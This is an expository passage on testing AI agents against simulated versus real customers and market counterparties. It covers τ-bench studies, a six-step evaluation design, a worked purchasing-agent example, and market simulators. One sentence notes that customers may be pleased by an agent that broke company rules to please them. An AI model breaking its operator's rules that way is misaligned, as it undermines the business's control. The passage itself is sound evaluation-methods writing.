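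Testing with simulated customers can make an agent's score too low on some tasks and too high on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries talk to a GPT-4o agent about 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. On tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8 percent of its conversations with people in the United States. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent of people.

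Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would have looked easier in any new set of runs. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

The scoring rule can be too strict as well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked people to judge their own conversations with τ-bench's agent. People disagreed with 70.6 percent of the benchmark's failing scores, judging those conversations successful. They also judged 33 percent of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partly successful. Customers aren't perfect judges either, since they may be happy with an agent that broke the company's rules to please them.

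### An evaluation in six steps

A good evaluation therefore measures the gap instead of assuming its direction. The design below adds one complication at a time:

1. Record every decision and the terms on offer at that moment, then report the paper and realised scores for the same decisions. This is Perold's implementation shortfall, and it has to include the orders that never went through.
2. Vary fees, delays and failed orders, and report whether the ranking of agents holds.
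3. Repeat the test with different amounts of money and different numbers of copies, changing one at a time.
4. Test the agent against four kinds of counterparties: some with fixed behaviour, some that follow a reactive rule, some that learn from earlier episodes, and some trained specifically to beat the agent.
5. Count refused access as failure, and separately report how well the agent did where it got in. If the agent completes the task at another site, count that as a success.
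6. Write down what the simulation predicts for a small live test, then run the live test and compare.

When testers vary the frictions, they should rerun the agent as well as recalculate its old results. Xu and colleagues point out that delays or a shortage of capital can change an agent's later trades, which a recalculation would miss. Testers should also include conditions between the best and the worst. In Xue's volatile markets, the ranking under near-ideal rules agreed less with the ranking under the default rules (0.21) than with the ranking under the harshest rules (0.52).

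A change in ranking also means little if the agents were almost tied. In Xue's comparisons, agreement with the near-ideal ranking was always 0.42 or lower when the Sharpe ratios of the first- and fifth-placed policies were less than 0.6 apart under the stricter rules. Testers should publish the uncertainty in each score and treat agents with nearly equal scores as tied.

The four kinds of counterparties test different things, and averaging their scores would hide the differences. A fixed counterparty tests whether the agent can do the basic task. One that follows a rule, such as the seller in TERMS-Bench, tests whether the agent can bargain with someone who responds to its offers. Zhang and colleagues can repeat each TERMS-Bench negotiation exactly from a stored random seed. Only a counterparty that learns can show whether the agent's results get worse as others gain experience. An opponent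 trained to beat the agent gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, but this bound is useful only when reported with the amount of training the opponent had.

The live test has to be large enough to detect an important gap. Suppose the simulation predicts a success rate of 80 percent, and the true rate is 64 percent. With 20 live tasks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the 16-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks, it is about 5 points, small enough to detect the difference. Testers who want to check the effect of scale need live tests of at least two sizes, because a single small test can't show whether the simulation's predictions hold for a large one.

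### A purchasing agent that places 100 orders

Suppose a company uses an agent to place 100 orders for goods that normally cost $1,000 each. The agent's paper score is the 12 percent, or $12,000, that its choices would save at the prices sellers quote to a buyer they don't know. In real use, sellers refuse 20 of the orders, and the company buys those goods at the normal price. The other 80 go through on worse terms than the agent expected.

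| Item | Calculation | Amount | Steps that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper saving | 100 × $120 | $12,000 | 1 |
| Refused orders | 20 × $120 | −$2,400 | 5 and 6 |
| Price changes before purchase | 80 × $20 | −$1,600 | 2 and 3 |
| Sellers who learn the agent's habits | 80 × $30 | −$2,400 | 4 |
| Fees | 80 × $7.50 | −$600 | 1 and 2 |
| Realised saving | | $5,000 | 1 |

Comparing the paper score with the realised score shows the total shortfall of $7,000. The company's records also show the fees and the refused orders, as long as the tester keeps those orders in the results. A simulation can include refusals, but only a live test can show how many real sellers turn the agent away.

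The price changes and the learned markups are harder to separate because both appear as higher prices. To tell them apart, the tester can use a second buyer account that the sellers don't know and request quotes for the same goods, once when the agent decides to buy and again when it pays. If the new account's quote rises by $20 in between, the price has changed by $20. If the agent then pays $30 more than the new account would, the sellers are treating the agent differently.

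Without the second account, the measured shortfall could leave out the learned markup. A seller who recognises the agent may quote it a higher price from the start. If the tester uses that quote as the paper price, the paper saving and the shortfall both look smaller, although the company still pays the extra $30.

The price change may be a friction or a reaction. To find out which, the tester can repeat the trial with 10 orders instead of 100. If prices then rise by only $8 before each purchase, rather than $20, the other $12 probably comes from the agent's own buying. In that case, $960 of the $1,600 loss would be a reaction to scale, and the remaining $640 could be ordinary price movement during the delay.

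A short live test could miss most of the loss from learning. Suppose the markup grows steadily from nothing on the first completed order to $60 on the eightieth, averaging $30. Over the first ten orders, it averages about $3.40. If it stays at $60 afterwards and nothing else changes, the next 100 orders will save $2,600 instead of $5,000. The tester should report results order by order as well as in total.

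The table also doesn't show how much the company would gain by fixing each problem. If sellers stopped refusing the agent, price changes, markups and fees would still apply to the 20 extra orders, so the company would save $62.50 on each. That comes to $1,250, about half of the $2,400 in the table.

A second agent has a paper saving of 9 percent, or $9,000. Every seller accepts its orders, and none can predict its habits. With the same price changes and fees, it saves 100 × ($90 − $20 − $7.50), or $6,250. That is 25 percent more than the first agent saves in use, even though the second agent's paper saving is 25 percent smaller.

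### Simulated markets

Market simulators let testers repeat such trials without spending real money. In ABIDES, a widely used open-source program, simulated traders send orders to a simulated exchange. According to *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all messages pass through a central queue, which lets the program model slow connections and computing time. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) lists several related tools, including StockSim, which tests groups of language models in a market that processes individual orders.

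In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) used the ABIDES simulator to compare two ways of testing a trader. The first was replay, which resends recorded orders to the exchange in their original sequence. They replayed an hour of real trading with 86,615 order events. In 100 separate runs, they added a purchase of twice the number of shares on offer at the best price, and they did the same for sales. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders did not change in response to the added trade.

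For the interactive test, Balch and colleagues replaced the recorded orders with 100 simple simulated traders. These traders chose at random whether to buy or sell, but set their prices based on their holdings, the market, and their estimate of the share's value. After a large order, the price settled at a new level. The order had changed the other traders' holdings and the prices they saw, which changed their later orders.

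Balch and colleagues ran each interactive trial twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it. The difference between the two price paths was the order's impact. Nobody can observe both paths in a real market. A simulation can provide both, but only for its own artificial traders.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the two methods came from reactions, because the methods also sized their orders differently. In the interactive market, the large order took every share on offer within 1 percent of the best price, while the orders in the replay were a multiple of the quantity at the best price alone. The interactive market's time units were also arbitrary. Balch and colleagues consider the lasting impact in the interactive market closer to existing theory, but they say it is unclear whether that market is realistic, and they don't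 declare either method better.

Their simulated traders react to prices but never learn how a particular trader behaves, so this kind of simulation can test the effect of scale but not of learning. By contrast, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes the simulators MarketSim, whose traders can adjust their strategies between trials, and PyMarketSim, which includes a trader that learns.

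In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) made the market makers learn too. A buyer had to acquire a fixed number of shares by a deadline. In each period, the market makers saw the combined orders of all traders, but not who sent them, and then quoted prices. Buying strategies designed around a fixed formula for how orders move prices did poorly once the market makers adapted. Market makers with an information advantage exploited the buyer's orders when they were predictable. This supports testing agents against counterparties that learn, although a simulated market can't show how often real market makers would succeed in exploiting them.

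Simulations with several learners can also produce errors unrelated to markets. If one learner sees another's order before choosing its own, it may learn to exploit the software's timing. ABIDES-MARL prevents this by pausing the market while the learners receive the same public information. Cheridito and colleagues also tried to reproduce a standard economic model in which private information gradually enters prices. They succeeded only when they restricted the agents to less flexible strategies.

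A tester can check a market simulator against known facts, such as the square-root law. A simulator that fails this test is a poor guide to capacity, but even one that passes may be wrong about how quickly other traders learn, because the law concerns prices and not what traders know about one another.

### Simulated users compared with people

For customer-service agents and assistants, the equivalent tool is a language model that plays the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that many researchers used such models but few had directly compared them with people. Several groups have since made that comparison.

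Changing only the simulated user can change an agent's score considerably. Seshadri and colleagues tested one GPT-4o agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with four models taking turns simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that their agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be wordier and more polite than the people. One percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's.

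Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users trained on real users' messages. Assistants did substantially worse with them than with ordinary simulated users.

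But a lower score alone doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or to behave more like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real people. They think this was mainly because the models couldn't follow the instructions for their role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

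A simulation can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer's results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Testers who check a simulation against only one group may wrongly conclude that it works for everyone.

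In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing quality checks can detect a bad simulated user. They introduced ten faults, such as giving the user the wrong goal, ending the conversation early or approving broken work, and compared each faulty conversation with a normal one that had the same starting request and agent. Three existing sets of checks detected only five or six of the faults. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The checks' combined scores were higher for users that approved broken work than for normal ones.

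Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then designed checks that detected all ten faults. This result probably overstates how well the checks work, because the researchers knew the faults when they designed them. A better test would use faults chosen by someone else. The researchers also compared six simulated users on 351 real work sessions. The simulated user that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. Ranking agents may therefore require a different simulated user than finding out what annoys customers.

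### Objections to reactive tests

Reactive tests take more work and computing than fixed ones. Detailed simulators are laborious to build and maintain, and training one of KataGo's opponents took more than 2,000 GPU-days. But testers need little more than good records to track quoted prices and count refusals, and an agent that only sorts its user's own files has no counterparties to simulate. To limit how much testing requires people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents in simulation first, then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

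Whether a test is worth its cost depends on the decision it could change. In the purchasing example, a reactive test would lead the company to choose the second agent, which saves $1,250 more per 100 orders. A test that cost $20,000 would pay for itself after 1,600 orders. If the company planned to place only 200, it would do better to skip the test or run a much cheaper one.

Another objection is that results are hard to reproduce, because a counterparty that learns may behave differently each time. Testers can reduce this problem by saving copies of the counterparty at several stages of training and publishing the training method, budget and random seeds. Every developer can then test against the same copies. But a saved copy has learned the weaknesses of an earlier agent, as KataGo's old opponents had, so testers also need results against newly trained counterparties.

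Fixed tests have a similar problem when they depend on commercial language models. Xue saved the models' answers but could not guarantee that later users would get the same ones, because none of the five model names identified a fixed version.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on the designer's assumptions about how others will respond. A fixed test also rests on an assumption, that nobody will respond, but a badly designed reaction can be worse than none. If simulated sellers are far more aggressive than real ones, a company may reject an agent that would have saved it money. Testers should try a range of plausible sellers. If the same agent does best with all of them, the ranking doesn't depend much on which sellers the testers assume. If the ranking changes, testers should report which assumption changed it and use the live test to find out which assumption is closer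 to the truth.

Agreement between several simulations is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may all have the same fault. For example, most of the general-purpose models that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested made the task too easy for the agent. Developers can also tune an agent to a known simulation, so testers should keep some counterparties secret. They should also use one group of people to improve the simulation and another to check it.

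Finally, a result from a test in which the environment reacts may not last. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, a model's share of questions sometimes fell almost to zero and then recovered, even when no new model had entered, so a ranking from a single date could have been misleading. Testers can report how results changed during the run, state the date and the number of copies of the agent, and repeat the test when the agent or its surroundings change substantially. For example, they might retest a shopping agent when its number of users doubles or a large store changes its access rules.

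Fixed tests still help to interpret such changes. If an agent's realised score falls while its score on fixed tasks stays the same, the agent probably hasn't become less capable, and the tester should look for a change in its environment.
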